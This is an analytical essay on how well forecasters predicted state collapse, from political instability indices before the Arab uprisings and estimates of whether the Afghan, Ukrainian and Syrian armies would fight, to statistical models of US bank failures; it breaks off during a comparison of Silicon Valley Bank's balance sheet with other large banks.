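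The worldwide test was also easier than a real forecast. The weights came from earlier data, but the researchers had chosen the four inputs after studying cases up to 2003, including 17 of the 21 onsets. The model placed three of the other four onsets in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

In a later test, *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, exactly the period that Goldstone and colleagues had used to validate it. The model did relatively poorly in more recent years, and the Arab uprisings were not the only reason. Two other forecasting models, one for nonviolent uprisings and one for armed conflict, had similar problems. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, even a large amount of Cold War data can't guarantee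 a good forecast for the 2020s.

### What the rankings showed before the Arab uprisings

The Task Force's model is public, but its forecasts for the CIA are not, as *Risk-analysis models could not predict Arab world upheavals* (2011) points out. The nearest public substitute is the University of Maryland's Peace and Conflict Instability Ledger, which uses the Task Force's definition of instability but a different model. That model's inputs are regime type, infant mortality, openness to trade, the size of the armed forces and war in neighbouring countries.

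In the edition by Hewitt, Wilkenfeld and Gurr (2010), Egypt's risk of instability was 6.0 times that of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Tunisia's was 3.2 times, Syria's 1.1 and Libya's 1.2, only slightly higher than Belgium's. The average OECD country had a 0.7% chance of instability over 2008–2010, so the chance was about 4% for Egypt, 2% for Tunisia and under 1% for Libya and Syria.

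Other indices gave no stronger warning. *Estimating State Instability* (Margolis 2012), an article in the CIA's journal, lists the four countries' rankings in four of these indices. The table adds the Ledger and shows, for each country, how many others each index ranked as riskier.

| Index | Tunisia | Egypt | Libya | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability Ledger, 2008–2010 | 86 | 62 | 113 | 115 |
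| Failed States Index, 2010 | 118 | 49 | 111 | 48 |
| State Fragility Index, 2009 | 100 | 48 | 100 | 75 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit, 2009 | 134 | 106 | 137 | 94 |
| Index of State Weakness, 2008 | 112 | 78 | 86 | 59 |

Tunisia, where the uprisings began, ranked behind at least 86 other countries on every one of these lists. *Predicting revolt*, a statistical study of the same failure, found that none of the fragility indices it tested predicted how much violence or regime change each Arab country experienced. A simpler model based on research about protest did better, but its designers already knew the outcomes when they built it.

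Hewitt, Wilkenfeld and Gurr (2012) defended the Ledger in its next edition. They pointed out that they had designed it to forecast civil war and state collapse, not mass protest. By their figures, 78 people had died in Tunisia's uprising and about 300 in Egypt's, too few for a civil war, and both states went on functioning. They accepted that the Ledger had clearly missed Libya.

This defence is reasonable for Tunisia and Egypt, but it means a government can fall within weeks without the Ledger's forecast being wrong. Later events in Syria also weakened the defence. The new edition used data from 2009 to forecast 2010–2012 and gave Syria a risk of about 0.9%. By the end of 2012, Syria was in a civil war that had killed tens of thousands of people. The historical base rate of about 5% over three years would have been a better forecast for both Libya and Syria.

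The Ledger rated the two countries so low mainly because they were consistent autocracies, and such governments had rarely collapsed in the 1950–2003 data used to set its weights. Middle East scholars had made much the same inference. Hewitt and colleagues suggested that a ruler's years in office might be worth testing as an input.

The same edition's successes got much less attention. It ranked Guinea-Bissau fourth in the world and Mali ninth. Soldiers overthrew the governments of both countries in the spring of 2012, and rebels seized the northern half of Mali.

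### Forecasts from news and social media

Infant mortality and regime type change slowly, so a model built on them gives nearly the same forecast in a tense month as in a quiet one. Event-data systems are meant to fix this. Their software scans news reports and records who did what to whom, such as a minister threatening a union or police shooting at a crowd. A model then searches these records for patterns that came before earlier crises.

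One of the most ambitious forecasting systems was the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which Lockheed Martin built for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. According to KDnuggets' *Pentagon's Prediction Software Didn't Spot Egypt Unrest* (2011), its modellers forecast 9 of 16 rebellions, political upheavals and outbreaks of ethnic violence in the right year, and 4 of the 16 in the right quarter. Guessing the quarter at random for those nine would get two or three right on average, so four is only weak evidence that the system could time events within a year. These figures also leave out false alarms.

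EMBERS, a system that scans open sources such as Twitter, produces much more specific forecasts. Each alert gives a date, a place, the group involved and the reason for the unrest. *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter* credits it with predicting the impeachment of Paraguay's president in 2012, Brazil's World Cup protests in 2013 and Venezuela's violent student protests in 2014. But EMBERS issued 45 to 50 alerts a day, or more than 16,000 a year, so three correct predictions are almost no evidence of its accuracy. Because large Latin American countries have protests nearly every day, a fair test would compare the alerts with a rule such as "there will be as many protests this week as last week".

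ViEWS, a research project in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead. Forecasts of deaths are easier to score than forecasts of collapse because there is a new count for every country each month, although a baseline of "no change" is hard to beat when most of the counts are zero. But a government can fall with few deaths, as Tunisia's did, so accurate forecasts of fighting don't necessarily help predict a collapse like the one in Leipzig.

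A convincing test of a forecasting system needs forecasts made before the event, but coups, revolutions and state failures are so rare that this takes years. With about three onsets a year worldwide, a new system would have to run for about a decade to cover 30 of them. Developers are therefore tempted to test on past events, which is especially risky with language models. A model trained on text from late 2025 was trained on reports that Nepal's prime minister resigned that September, so asking it to "forecast" the resignation mostly tests recall.

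Some researchers have forecast instability over whole decades. In 2010, Peter Turchin used historical cycles of unrest to predict that instability in the United States and Western Europe would peak around 2020. *A perfect storm* (DeFranco, 2020) reports that researchers found a dramatic rise ten years later. The forecast was public and dated, and it correctly predicted the direction of change. But Turchin co-wrote the assessment, and a single forecast can't establish a track record. Rising unrest is also much less severe than collapse, and the American and West European states continued to function.

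### Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar

Models built before 2024 can be tested on three governments that fell to mass protest in 2024 and 2025. In Bangladesh, students began protesting over quotas for government jobs, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India on 5 August 2024 after security forces killed hundreds of people. Nepal's prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned on 9 September 2025, the day after police shot young people protesting against corruption and a ban on social media. In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began the same month. An elite army unit joined the protesters in October, and the army took power within days.

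The Ledger's 2012 edition ranked Bangladesh 20th of 163 countries, Nepal about 26th and Madagascar about 71st. Those forecasts expired in 2012, so they can't count as hits or misses for 2024 and 2025. But they were meant to capture slow-changing weaknesses, and Bangladesh and Nepal were in the top fifth more than a decade before their governments fell. That is some evidence of lasting vulnerability, though anyone who acted on Bangladesh's ranking in 2012 would have been 12 years early.

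The scores were less stable than the word "structural" suggests. Bangladesh's score went from 13.1 to 3.0 and back to 12.0 in three successive editions, mostly because coders stopped classifying the country as a partial democracy and then started again. Madagascar's fell from 12.0 to 4.2 after its government became more autocratic following Andry Rajoelina's seizure of power in 2009. But an army that has just removed one president may also remove the next, and the unit that helped Rajoelina take power turned against him in 2025. Hewitt and colleagues warn that such sudden drops in score probably exaggerate the real change in risk.

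The definition of instability also affects whether forecasts for these three cases are scored as correct. Under the Task Force's rules, Nepal's upheaval would probably not count as instability, because there was no civil war and civilian government continued. A model that ranked Nepal high for 2025 would therefore be scored as raising a false alarm, even though protesters brought down the government in two days. Madagascar's military takeover would count if it moved the country far enough towards autocracy. Bangladesh is harder to classify, because the UN's human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died, but most were protesters rather than fighters in a war.

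### Is a ranking enough?

The main criticism of these models is that they identify chronically weak states but give little indication of when one will fall. Goldstone and colleagues' own results support this. When they used data from four years before the onset of instability instead of two, the model still classified about 75% of cases correctly. A model that detected approaching crises should be much less accurate four years ahead.

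Margolis adds that the riskiest countries, such as Somalia, surprise no one. He proposes a "warm Pepsi test", which a model fails if a sharp undergraduate could supply the same information in exchange for a warm Pepsi. He also objects that a government can't tell from a probability whether to prepare for a coup, a civil war or a flood of refugees. He therefore prefers a structured method in which country experts track a state's authority, its ability to adapt and its legitimacy. But he offers no record of forecasts to show that the method works better, and he repeats the models' 80% success rate without mentioning the false alarms.

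The Task Force's model partly passes the Pepsi test. Goldstone and colleagues ran it on sub-Saharan Africa alone, where a student could not score well just by naming poor countries, and it classified about 85% of cases correctly. It also outperformed a well-known set of inputs that James Fearon and David Laitin used to explain civil wars, by 82% to 71%.

Supporters can also reply that a ranking is enough for deciding where to look. In the worldwide test, a government that assigned analysts to the 25 riskiest countries each year would have covered 18 of the 21 onsets, while choosing 25 countries at random would have covered about four. The analysts could then look for what no annual statistic measures, such as whether the army would obey an order to shoot. Thirteen false alarms for each correct one are acceptable for this purpose, because an alarm calls for some extra attention and not an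 evacuation.

The reply holds only if the ranking is accurate, and analysts who followed the ranking in 2010 would have focused on countries other than Libya and Syria. Margolis notes that none of the models accounts for how much a country's instability would matter to the United States. Egypt had about 80 million people and a peace treaty with Israel, so even a 4% risk there could justify more attention than a much higher risk in a small country with few neighbours.

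## Judging whether an army will fight in Afghanistan, Ukraine and Syria

A statistical model can flag a weak state, but it can't predict whether the soldiers guarding the capital will shoot, surrender or go home. Three armies faced that choice between 2021 and 2024. US agencies expected the Afghan army to hold Kabul for months, but it gave up in days. They also expected Ukraine's army to lose Kyiv in days, but it held the city. Hardly anyone expected Syria's army to face the choice at all.

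### How long would Kabul hold?

In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban, the Islamist movement it had driven from power in 2001, to withdraw all its troops and contractors. On 14 April 2021 President Biden announced that they would leave by 11 September. The estimates below come from the White House's *U.S. Withdrawal from Afghanistan* (2023), the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Reports warned of Afghan defeat*, a Wall Street Journal review, republished by Fox News, of classified summaries, and Martinez's *Kabul could soon fall to Taliban* (2021).

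| Date in 2021 | Whose estimate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Intelligence community | The Taliban could take Kabul within a year or two |
| 27 April | Intelligence community | A takeover is at least 18 months away |
| 17 May | CIA | The government will fall by the end of the year |
| 7 July | Defense Intelligence Agency | The government will hold Kabul |
| 23 July (date of US report) | Afghan vice president and foreign minister | The government will fall in October (vice president) or September (foreign minister) |
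| 12 August (date of news report) | US military | Kabul could fall in 90 days |

Kabul fell on 15 August. The CIA's May forecast was right as worded, but its analysts had expected the collapse shortly after the Americans left. Thousands of US troops had to fly back in to evacuate people. None of the nearly two dozen reports that the Journal reviewed predicted that the Taliban would reach Kabul while US forces were still there.

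The estimates got shorter but no more accurate. On 27 April the forecast was 18 months, about five times the 110 days the government had left. On 12 August the forecast was 90 days, thirty times the three days it had left.

One likely reason is that many forecasters started counting from the departure of the last American soldier. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, thinks the count should start at Biden's announcement of the withdrawal, because that was when Afghans on both sides concluded that the Taliban would win. If he is right, the forecasts should be compared with the four months the government lasted after the announcement.

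The agencies also disagreed with one another. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the Pentagon, did not explore scenarios of collapse. The CIA had done so since April 2020, when its Red Cell, a team that writes alternative assessments, issued a paper titled "How Afghanistan Collapses After U.S. Pullout". Mazzetti, Barnes and Goldman (2021) reported that by July 2021 many intelligence reports cast doubt on whether any Afghan forces would seriously resist. That month, 23 US embassy staff sent a cable warning of a possible collapse and calling for a bigger evacuation effort, according to the Washington Times (2023). Meanwhile, the United States was closing the bases from which it gathered intelligence, and the CIA had stopped its annual district-by-district assessments.

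Officials who took the danger seriously faced Kuran's problem that forecasting a collapse can help cause it. The White House explains that an early evacuation order could have started the collapse by showing that Washington had lost confidence in the Afghan army. Officials therefore sent Americans tens of thousands of private messages urging them to leave, but did not order the evacuation until 14 August. But they had moved troops into the region earlier in the summer, so reinforcements reached Kabul within 48 hours.

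### Why the Afghan forces gave up

The first provincial capital fell on 6 August, and within ten days the Taliban held 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces. The fullest account of the causes is *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the US special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction (SIGAR). In an interim report covered by VOA, SIGAR called the American withdrawal the single most important factor. The final report lists six short-term causes and eight deeper ones.

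The withdrawal agreement hurt the Afghan army long before the last Americans left. US airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020. Almost half of the 2020 strikes came in the two months before the signing, so the monthly rate afterward was more than 80% lower than in 2019. The Afghan government also had to release 5,000 Taliban prisoners, many of whom went back to fighting. Parts of the agreement were secret, so the Taliban could tell isolated garrisons that Washington had already promised the Taliban their district.

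The Afghan air force depended on foreign contractors to repair its aircraft. Before June 2021 they could fix a Black Hawk helicopter within 24 hours, according to the former army chief Haibatullah Alizai. After they left, a broken one had to be sent to Dubai for weeks or months. Another general, Sami Sadat, said 60% of the Black Hawks were soon grounded. Hundreds of small outposts relied on those aircraft for ammunition, food and the evacuation of wounded soldiers, because the Taliban had cut the roads.

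The army was also smaller than its records showed. In the spring of 2019 the defence ministry had about 181,000 soldiers on its books, but the American-funded payroll system listed fewer than 80,000 as eligible for pay. The Pentagon attributed the gap partly to staffing changes. Inflated rolls can't explain the defeat by themselves, because even if all of the missing 100,000 were fictitious, the official total of 300,000 soldiers and police would fall only to 200,000, against the 80,000 Taliban fighters that Washington counted.

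Surrender deals explain much of the speed of the Afghan army's collapse. Taliban commanders telephoned outposts they had surrounded, or sent village elders, and offered to spare anyone who handed over his weapons. In one province, elders spent ten days negotiating the surrender of seven outposts, and at least 120 soldiers and police left safely. Many of the men who received such offers had not been paid for months. One former official described the Taliban offering police 5,000 afghanis for travel expenses. When the police left, nearby soldiers assumed that there had been a deal and that they would be killed, so they fled too, much as depositors in a bank run withdraw their money because others have.

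*Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, stresses that Afghan forces fought fiercely in many areas, so it would be wrong to conclude that they refused to fight. A former deputy defence minister estimated that 4,000 of them died in the final six weeks. The army's 215th Corps, in Helmand province, kept fighting for two days after President Ashraf Ghani fled the country.

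The Pentagon and the State Department denied SIGAR access to their staff, so it relied heavily on former Afghan officials and officers, who had reason to blame Washington or Ghani. Sadat, for example, said that 98% of US airstrikes stopped "overnight", a bigger drop than the yearly totals support. SIGAR also identified its fourteen causes already knowing the outcome, and nobody can tell from a single collapse which of them were necessary.

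### The army that was supposed to lose Kyiv

The war in Ukraine tested these explanations six months later. The CIA and Britain's MI6 correctly forecast that Russia would invade, while several European services refused to believe it, according to a Guardian investigation reprinted in the Taipei Times (2026). But both agencies assumed that Russia would win quickly. The Washington Examiner's *After embarrassing miscues, US seeks better ways to predict will to fight* reports that Congress heard in February 2022 that Kyiv would fall in three or four days and the war would last two weeks. Russia invaded on 24 February, failed to take Kyiv, and withdrew from its outskirts about five weeks later.

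An analyst who applied the obvious lessons of Kabul to Ukraine in 2022 would have wrongly predicted that its army would collapse. Ukraine had serious corruption, an untested president and an army that looked weaker than its enemy. American trainers left shortly before the war, and the United States evacuated its embassy staff nearly two weeks before the invasion, although Ukraine objected that this would undermine confidence. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, most of the Ukrainian servicemen stationed there had stayed behind or changed sides. The army still fought in 2022, so none of these conditions is enough to make an army collapse.

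The analysts may also have overcorrected, because they had just overrated one army that the United States had trained and were wary of overrating another. Senator Angus King complained, "We overestimated the Afghans' will to fight, underestimated the Ukrainians' will to fight". A general rule to be more pessimistic or more optimistic would have improved one of these forecasts and worsened the other.

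Misjudging the will to fight may not have been the main error in Ukraine. General Scott Berrier, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in March 2022 that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will and that this was "a bad assessment on my part". Two months later he said that the intelligence community as a whole had never judged them unwilling to fight. *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, 2022) reports that analysts also counted Russia's weapons and assumed that its army could use them. Russia failed to control the air or secure its battlefield communications. Its army's low morale and lack of experienced sergeants were well known, but analysts had not foreseen how much these would matter in combination.

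There had also been good evidence that the Ukrainians would fight. US agencies had seen private polling that suggested strong support for resistance, and civilians in Kharkiv were training for guerrilla warfare. Ukrainian troops had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east for eight years.

CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War*, by Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, examined outside experts' judgements and found the certainty of leading specialists as remarkable as their error. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) replied that wars are inherently hard to predict. If so, an expert could reasonably have given Kyiv a 60% chance of falling, but had little reason to be sure it would fall.

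The warnings may have helped Ukraine hold out, since American and British anti-tank missiles reached it in the weeks before the war. But Ukrainian leaders publicly discounted the warnings until shortly before the invasion, so preparation can explain only part of the outcome. The forecast that Ukraine would lose, however, made Washington hesitate to send advanced weapons, which it expected Russia to capture.

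### Damascus, December 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government had survived 13 years of civil war, and by 2024 many governments were treating its survival as settled. The Arab League had readmitted Syria in May 2023. In July 2024 Italy and seven other EU countries asked the union to reconsider its isolation of Assad, and Turkey's president offered to meet him. On 2 December, Reuters reported that American and Emirati officials had discussed easing sanctions if he distanced himself from Iran. These moves are not forecasts, since governments also deal with rulers they consider weak, but few would have made them if they had expected Assad to fall by the end of the year.

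On 27 November an alliance led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist rebel group, attacked from its enclave in the north-west, saying it was responding to shelling. Aleppo, the country's second city, fell within about three days, and Hama fell on 5 December. By 7 December US officials were telling reporters that the government might fall within days. Assad fled to Moscow the next day. Iran had propped him up for years, and its foreign minister said that the army's inability to resist had surprised him.

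The causes look familiar. Ordinary soldiers earned a few tens of dollars a month at most, and officers took bribes to let conscripts stay at home, so units had fewer men than their rolls showed. Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, after Aleppo had fallen. He had relied on foreign forces for much of the fighting, but Russia had moved its attention to Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened the Lebanese militia Hezbollah that autumn, and many Iranian advisers had left. The rebels promised safety to soldiers who laid down their arms. In 2011 officers from Assad's own Alawite minority had stayed loyal, as Gause expected, but by 2024 too few soldiers were willing to fight under them.

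The Syrian case suggests judging an army's record by what it did without an ally's forces. Assad's army survived its worst crisis, in 2015, because the Russian air force intervened. The same year, the Taliban seized the Afghan city of Kunduz, and US forces helped retake it. Observers could take these episodes as proof that each government would hold, but they mainly showed what its ally could do. Ukraine's army, by contrast, had done its own fighting since 2014.

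An earlier Afghan army, Najibullah's, held out for three years after Soviet troops left in 1989, while Soviet money, fuel and weapons kept arriving. Moscow cut off that aid at the start of 1992, and the government fell in April. This suggests that an army can survive the loss of foreign troops if supplies continue, and that in 2021 the departure of the contractors mattered more than that of the foreign troops.

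### A belief that no evidence could overturn

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied a similar failure for the CIA after the Iranian revolution, and later published his report in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). CIA analysts had believed that the shah would order his army to crush the protests if they seriously threatened him. When he didn't, they concluded that the protests were not yet serious. Each week without a crackdown reassured them, though it could equally have meant that the shah was unwilling to order one, and only his fall could prove them wrong. In February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the government collapsed the same day.

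Jervis thought the belief was reasonable, given what the shah had done before. The analysts' mistake was failing to notice how little they could infer from the evidence, and so failing to warn their readers.

Ghani made the same kind of mistake about the United States. Three American presidents had signalled that they wanted to leave, and each time the troops had stayed. He came to believe that Afghanistan was too important to abandon, and a State Department official told SIGAR that he took the withdrawal announcement as an attempt to influence his behaviour rather than as a warning. On 1 August 2021 he was still presenting a plan to stabilize the country within six months.

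### What could anyone have measured?

The US military had rated Afghan units since 2005, but it mostly measured what was easy to count, such as trained soldiers and delivered equipment. It also kept changing the scale. In 2010 it renamed the lowest grade from "ineffective" to "established", so that no grade sounded like failure. SIGAR found that none of the rating systems measured morale, and concluded that this was why the military and the intelligence agencies overestimated how long the Afghan army would last.

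Nobody needed to read soldiers' minds to do better. Several observable facts bear directly on whether a soldier will stay at his post:

- **Pay.** How many months has he gone without it, and does he exist?
- **Supply.** When did his outpost last receive food and ammunition, and can a helicopter still evacuate the wounded?
- **Desertion.** How many men leave each month, compared with the usual number?
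- **Surrender bargains.** How many posts nearby have given up without a fight, and what happened to the men?

Warning signs are useful only when compared with their usual levels. The Afghan army lost about a third of its soldiers every year and kept going, so an analyst who treated high attrition as a sign of imminent collapse would have raised false alarms for a decade. Local truces with the Taliban were also common. The best available warning probably came in May 2021, three months before Kabul fell, when six bases in one province and 26 outposts and bases in four others surrendered. Other signs came too late to help much. The finance minister resigned and flew out on 10 August, Trofimov reports, and Ghani told the airport to stop other senior officials from leaving.

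The same four questions would have had worrying answers in Syria and fairly reassuring ones in Ukraine. But this doesn't test the questions, because they are being fitted to cases whose outcomes are already known.

### Has any method been tested?

Later reviews recommended little. SIGAR made no recommendations. The Combating Terrorism Center's article calls for assessments that give more weight to morale and other non-material factors. The White House advises planning early for unlikely disasters and reports that some of the most accurate insights about Afghanistan came from simulation exercises, but it gives no details to check this against. It also decided to warn more loudly and evacuate sooner, and did both in Ethiopia, when rebels threatened the capital in late 2021, and in Ukraine, though neither capital fell. Some false alarms are acceptable if they only lead to early evacuation, but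 the harm is too great if they lead governments to withhold weapons from an army they expect to lose.

KVIA reported that in 2022 the National Intelligence Council began reviewing how intelligence agencies judge will to fight, with Afghanistan and Ukraine as case studies. James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence who had spoken with the working group, said the group was "not having a lot of success". He considers will to fight a mystery that nobody can know in advance, and advises agencies to heavily caveat any forecast of it.

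Researchers have made more progress in defining will to fight than in predicting it. In 2018 the research organization RAND published a model that breaks a unit's will into 29 factors, including pay, cohesion, leadership and trust in the state. Adding such factors to combat simulations changed the results, which shows that they matter inside the simulation. In a 2017 study, the psychologist Ángel Gómez, the anthropologist Scott Atran and colleagues interviewed fighters at the front in Iraq. Those who put a sacred cause above even their families expressed the most willingness to make major sacrifices. These men had already chosen to fight, so the study is weak evidence about conscripts who are deciding whether to desert.

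No public record shows that any of these methods has produced dated forecasts that someone later scored. Wars are too rare to provide many tests of forecasts about whole armies, but a single war provides hundreds of smaller tests. In Afghanistan, analysts could have ranked outposts or districts each month by their risk of surrender and checked the ranking a month later. The Afghan command made one such judgement informally and got it wrong. Alizai and his colleagues expected Helmand, in the Taliban's southern heartland, to fall first, so they sent reinforcements there. They thought they could control the north, which had a long reputation for resisting the Taliban. Seven northern provinces fell in five days, and the corps in Helmand was the last in the country to stop fighting.

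## Predicting bank failures and bank runs

Bank failures leave better records for testing forecasts than the collapse of armies does. American banks have filed balance sheets since the Civil War, and a bank's failure has a definite date, so economists can check whether banks that later failed looked different beforehand. The largest such study, *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), uses the accounts of about 37,000 US banks from 1863 to 2024, of which 5,120 failed.

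The data leave out 1942 to 1958, and before that they cover only nationally chartered banks, whose market share fell from about 80% in the 1870s to 45% in the 1930s. They are especially useful because they include seven decades in which depositors had good reason to run, since federal deposit insurance did not begin until 1934.

### What the accounts showed

Most failing banks weakened slowly. In the sample since 1959, the share of bad loans rose by about 10 percentage points in the five years before failure, and equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses, fell by about 8% of assets. Their decline often followed rapid growth. Across the whole sample, failing banks' assets grew by 34% after inflation between ten and three years before failure, then shrank.

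Failing banks also relied more and more on "noncore funding", such as fixed-term deposits and borrowing from financial markets. This funding costs more than ordinary deposits, and its lenders react faster to bad news. A bank may turn to it because it is losing money, and the extra cost then adds to the losses. Correia and colleagues do not try to establish whether noncore funding is a cause or a symptom of a bank's decline, and a forecaster doesn't need to know.

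Their model for modern banks uses profits as a share of assets, noncore funding as a share of assets, the combination of the two, and growth over the previous three years. It also includes the bank's age, economic growth and inflation. National banks before 1934 did not have to report their income, so for them the researchers used accumulated profits as a share of equity. To imitate a real forecast, they estimated the model on the first ten years of data, used it to forecast failures, then added another year and repeated both steps.

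The table gives the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a bank that failed above one that didn't.

| Failure within | 1863–1934, all data | 1863–1934, earlier data only | 1959–2024, all data | 1959–2024, earlier data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 86.4% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| 3 years | 79.9% | 81.0% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| 5 years | 73.9% | 77.5% | 83.1% | 80.5% |

The model does nearly as well when it uses only earlier data, so it does more than describe the past. This test is still somewhat easier than a real forecast, because the researchers chose the inputs after studying which banks had failed.

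In the modern sample, the profit measure alone predicts failure within a year almost as well as the full model does. Before 1934 it was much weaker, with an AUC of 68%, partly because banks could delay admitting that a loan had gone bad. Noncore funding alone had an AUC of 80% in those years, so how a bank borrowed predicted failure better than its stated profits did.

Banks in the worst 5% on both measures had a 27% chance of failing within three years, both before 1934 and since 1959. The average chance was 2.5% in the earlier period and 1% in the later one.

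### How many of the alarms are false

In the modern sample, only about 34 of every 10,000 banks fail in a given year, so even a model with an AUC of 95% raises many false alarms. Correia and colleagues report how many failures and survivors their model flags at different cut-offs, so we can work out how many correct warnings and false alarms a supervisor watching 10,000 banks would get.

| Flag a bank if its predicted risk exceeds | Failures caught, out of 34 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
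|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 | 1,440 | 1 in 46 |
| 2% | 30 | 550 | 1 in 19 |
| 5% | 25 | 150 | 1 in 7 |
| 10% | 17 | 40 | 3 in 10 |

These figures come from the model fitted to the whole period, so a real forecaster would do a little worse. Even so, the 5% cut-off compares well with the Political Instability Task Force's model, where 1 alarm in 14 was right. The result is especially good because bank failures are only about a fifth as common as the onset of political instability. Some of the 150 wrongly flagged banks will fail a year or two later.

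The right cut-off depends on what the supervisor does about the banks it flags. Sending examiners to 550 sound banks to find 30 failing ones may be worthwhile, but closing 40 sound banks to catch 17 failing ones would not be.

Adding up the risks of individual banks also gives a forecast of how many will fail each year. This forecast explains 81% of the variation in the yearly failure rate since 1970 and 40% over the full period, largely because many more banks failed in the Great Depression than their accounts implied.

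### Why predictable failures mean that people react late

In Goldstein and Pauzner's model of runs, depositors leave as soon as they see that a bank's health has fallen below a cutoff. If real depositors did this, a bank with a 40% risk of failure would not last long enough to appear in the next year's accounts. Forecasters can predict failures from public information only because depositors stay after it appears.

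Before deposit insurance, depositors in a failed bank lost 34% of their money on average. In the year before they failed, about a third of failing banks had a predicted risk above 40% of failing within three years. A depositor in such a bank faced an expected loss of at least 0.40 × 0.34, or about 14% over three years, and should have demanded between 4 and 5 percentage points of extra interest a year. Correia and colleagues estimate that between a fifth and a half of failing banks would have had to pay more than 5 points extra, depending on how much depositors disliked risk. In 1929, the year for which the researchers cite data, hardly any bank paid rates that high.

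They suggest that depositors were inattentive, which is likely. But the public balance sheets were also hard to use, because a depositor in 1900 would have had to compare thousands of them by hand without knowing which figures mattered.

Since 1934, supervisors have usually decided when a bank fails. Insured depositors have little reason to leave, and in the modern data they add money to banks in the five years before those banks fail. After the 2008 crisis, the failure rate peaked in 2010. A 1991 law gives a bank that has nearly run out of capital 90 days to raise more or close, but a bank can be in serious trouble for years before then.

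This offers another explanation for the model's modern accuracy. Some of the banks it flags may already be insolvent, and their failure becomes easier to forecast the longer supervisors wait to close them. The five-year AUC of about 80% is therefore a better guide to how well the accounts predict failure in advance.

### Could a run kill a solvent bank?

Runs were common before deposit insurance. Failing banks lost 14% of their deposits on average between their last balance sheet and their closure, and a quarter lost more than 20%. Correia and colleagues count an outflow of more than 7.5% as a run and find that their model predicts failures with runs about as well as other failures. If runs had often destroyed healthy banks at random, as Diamond and Dybvig's theory allows, the model should have been worse at predicting failures with runs.

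Runs might still have caused weak but solvent banks to fail. To estimate how often this happened, the researchers looked at how much the official receivers later recovered from the failed banks' assets. The average was 52% of book value.

Suppose a bank has assets with a book value of 100 and debts of 80, and the receiver collects 60 from the assets. The bank looks insolvent, but closing it may have destroyed some of its value. If receivership reduced the value of the assets by 20%, they were worth 60 / 0.8 = 75 before the closure, still less than the debts. If the bank's customers and reputation added another 10% to that, the total was 82.5, and the bank was solvent until the run.

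In general, a bank was insolvent even without a run if *R*(1 + *v*)/(1 − *ρ*) < *ℓ*. Here *R* is the share of assets recovered, *v* the extra value of the business, *ρ* the share lost in receivership and *ℓ* the debts as a share of assets. Nobody can observe *v* or *ρ*, so whether a bank counts as insolvent depends on the values one assumes for them.

| Assumed *ρ* and *v* | Failed banks that were insolvent anyway | Failures in which a run could have killed a solvent bank |
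|---|---|---|
| 0% each | 81% | Under 8% |
| 5% each | 68% | 13% |
| 10% each | 54% | 22% |

Correia and colleagues consider the first and last rows extreme. If both figures were 20%, only 31% of the failed banks would have been insolvent anyway, and runs could have mattered much more. Figures that high seem unlikely, because receivers usually avoided selling in a hurry (the median receivership lasted six years) and few people would pay much for a failing bank's business. The evidence supports "a modest share" but not a precise figure.

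Bank examiners at the time blamed runs for less than 2% of the failures they classified, but their classifications are missing for 1932 and 1933, when runs may have mattered most.

### Do insurance and rescues hide the runs?

Banks' accounts predicted failures well from 1863 to 1934, even though depositors had no federal insurance and the United States had no central bank for most of that period. These results are therefore hard to dismiss by arguing that deposit insurance and government rescues prevent the runs that would show how fragile sound banks are.

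The objection is stronger if the question is about runs rather than failures. Correia, Luck and Verner explain in *Bank Failures* (2026), a review of the wider evidence, that healthy banks sometimes faced runs but usually survived. These banks borrowed from other banks, raised new capital, got an examiner to vouch for them, or stopped paying out cash until the panic passed. *Failing Banks* doesn't count it as a failure when a bank briefly stopped payments and then reopened. But customers couldn't withdraw their money in the meantime, so some of these episodes would qualify as sudden, temporary collapses.

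The evidence from the Great Depression is also less clear. Failing banks lost more deposits then than in other periods, and Federal Reserve records from 1929–33 suggest that a shortage of cash played a larger part than usual. Losses were still the main problem, according to Correia and colleagues, but panic may have spread failure to banks that would have survived in a calmer year. If so, banks' accounts are least reliable for predicting failure in the crises that matter most.

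No one can fully answer the objection for modern banks. Only 3% of the failures since 1993 involved the loss of more than a fifth of deposits, so the data from those years include very few severe runs to fit a model to. When a severe run did occur in March 2023, the government guaranteed all deposits at two failed banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, within days. We can't know how many other banks would have faced runs without the guarantee.

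### Silicon Valley Bank's accounts

Silicon Valley Bank took in large deposits from technology companies during the boom of 2020 and 2021 and put much of the money into long-term bonds, mostly backed by mortgages and guaranteed by the government or its agencies. *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter in the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, compares the bank's parent company with other large US banks at the end of 2022.

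| | Silicon Valley Bank | Average large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, share of assets | 35% | 58% |
| Bonds and other securities, share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Securities labelled "held to maturity" | 78% | 42% |
| Uninsured deposits, share of all deposits | 94% | 41% |
| Core capital, share of risk-weighted assets | 12% | 10% |

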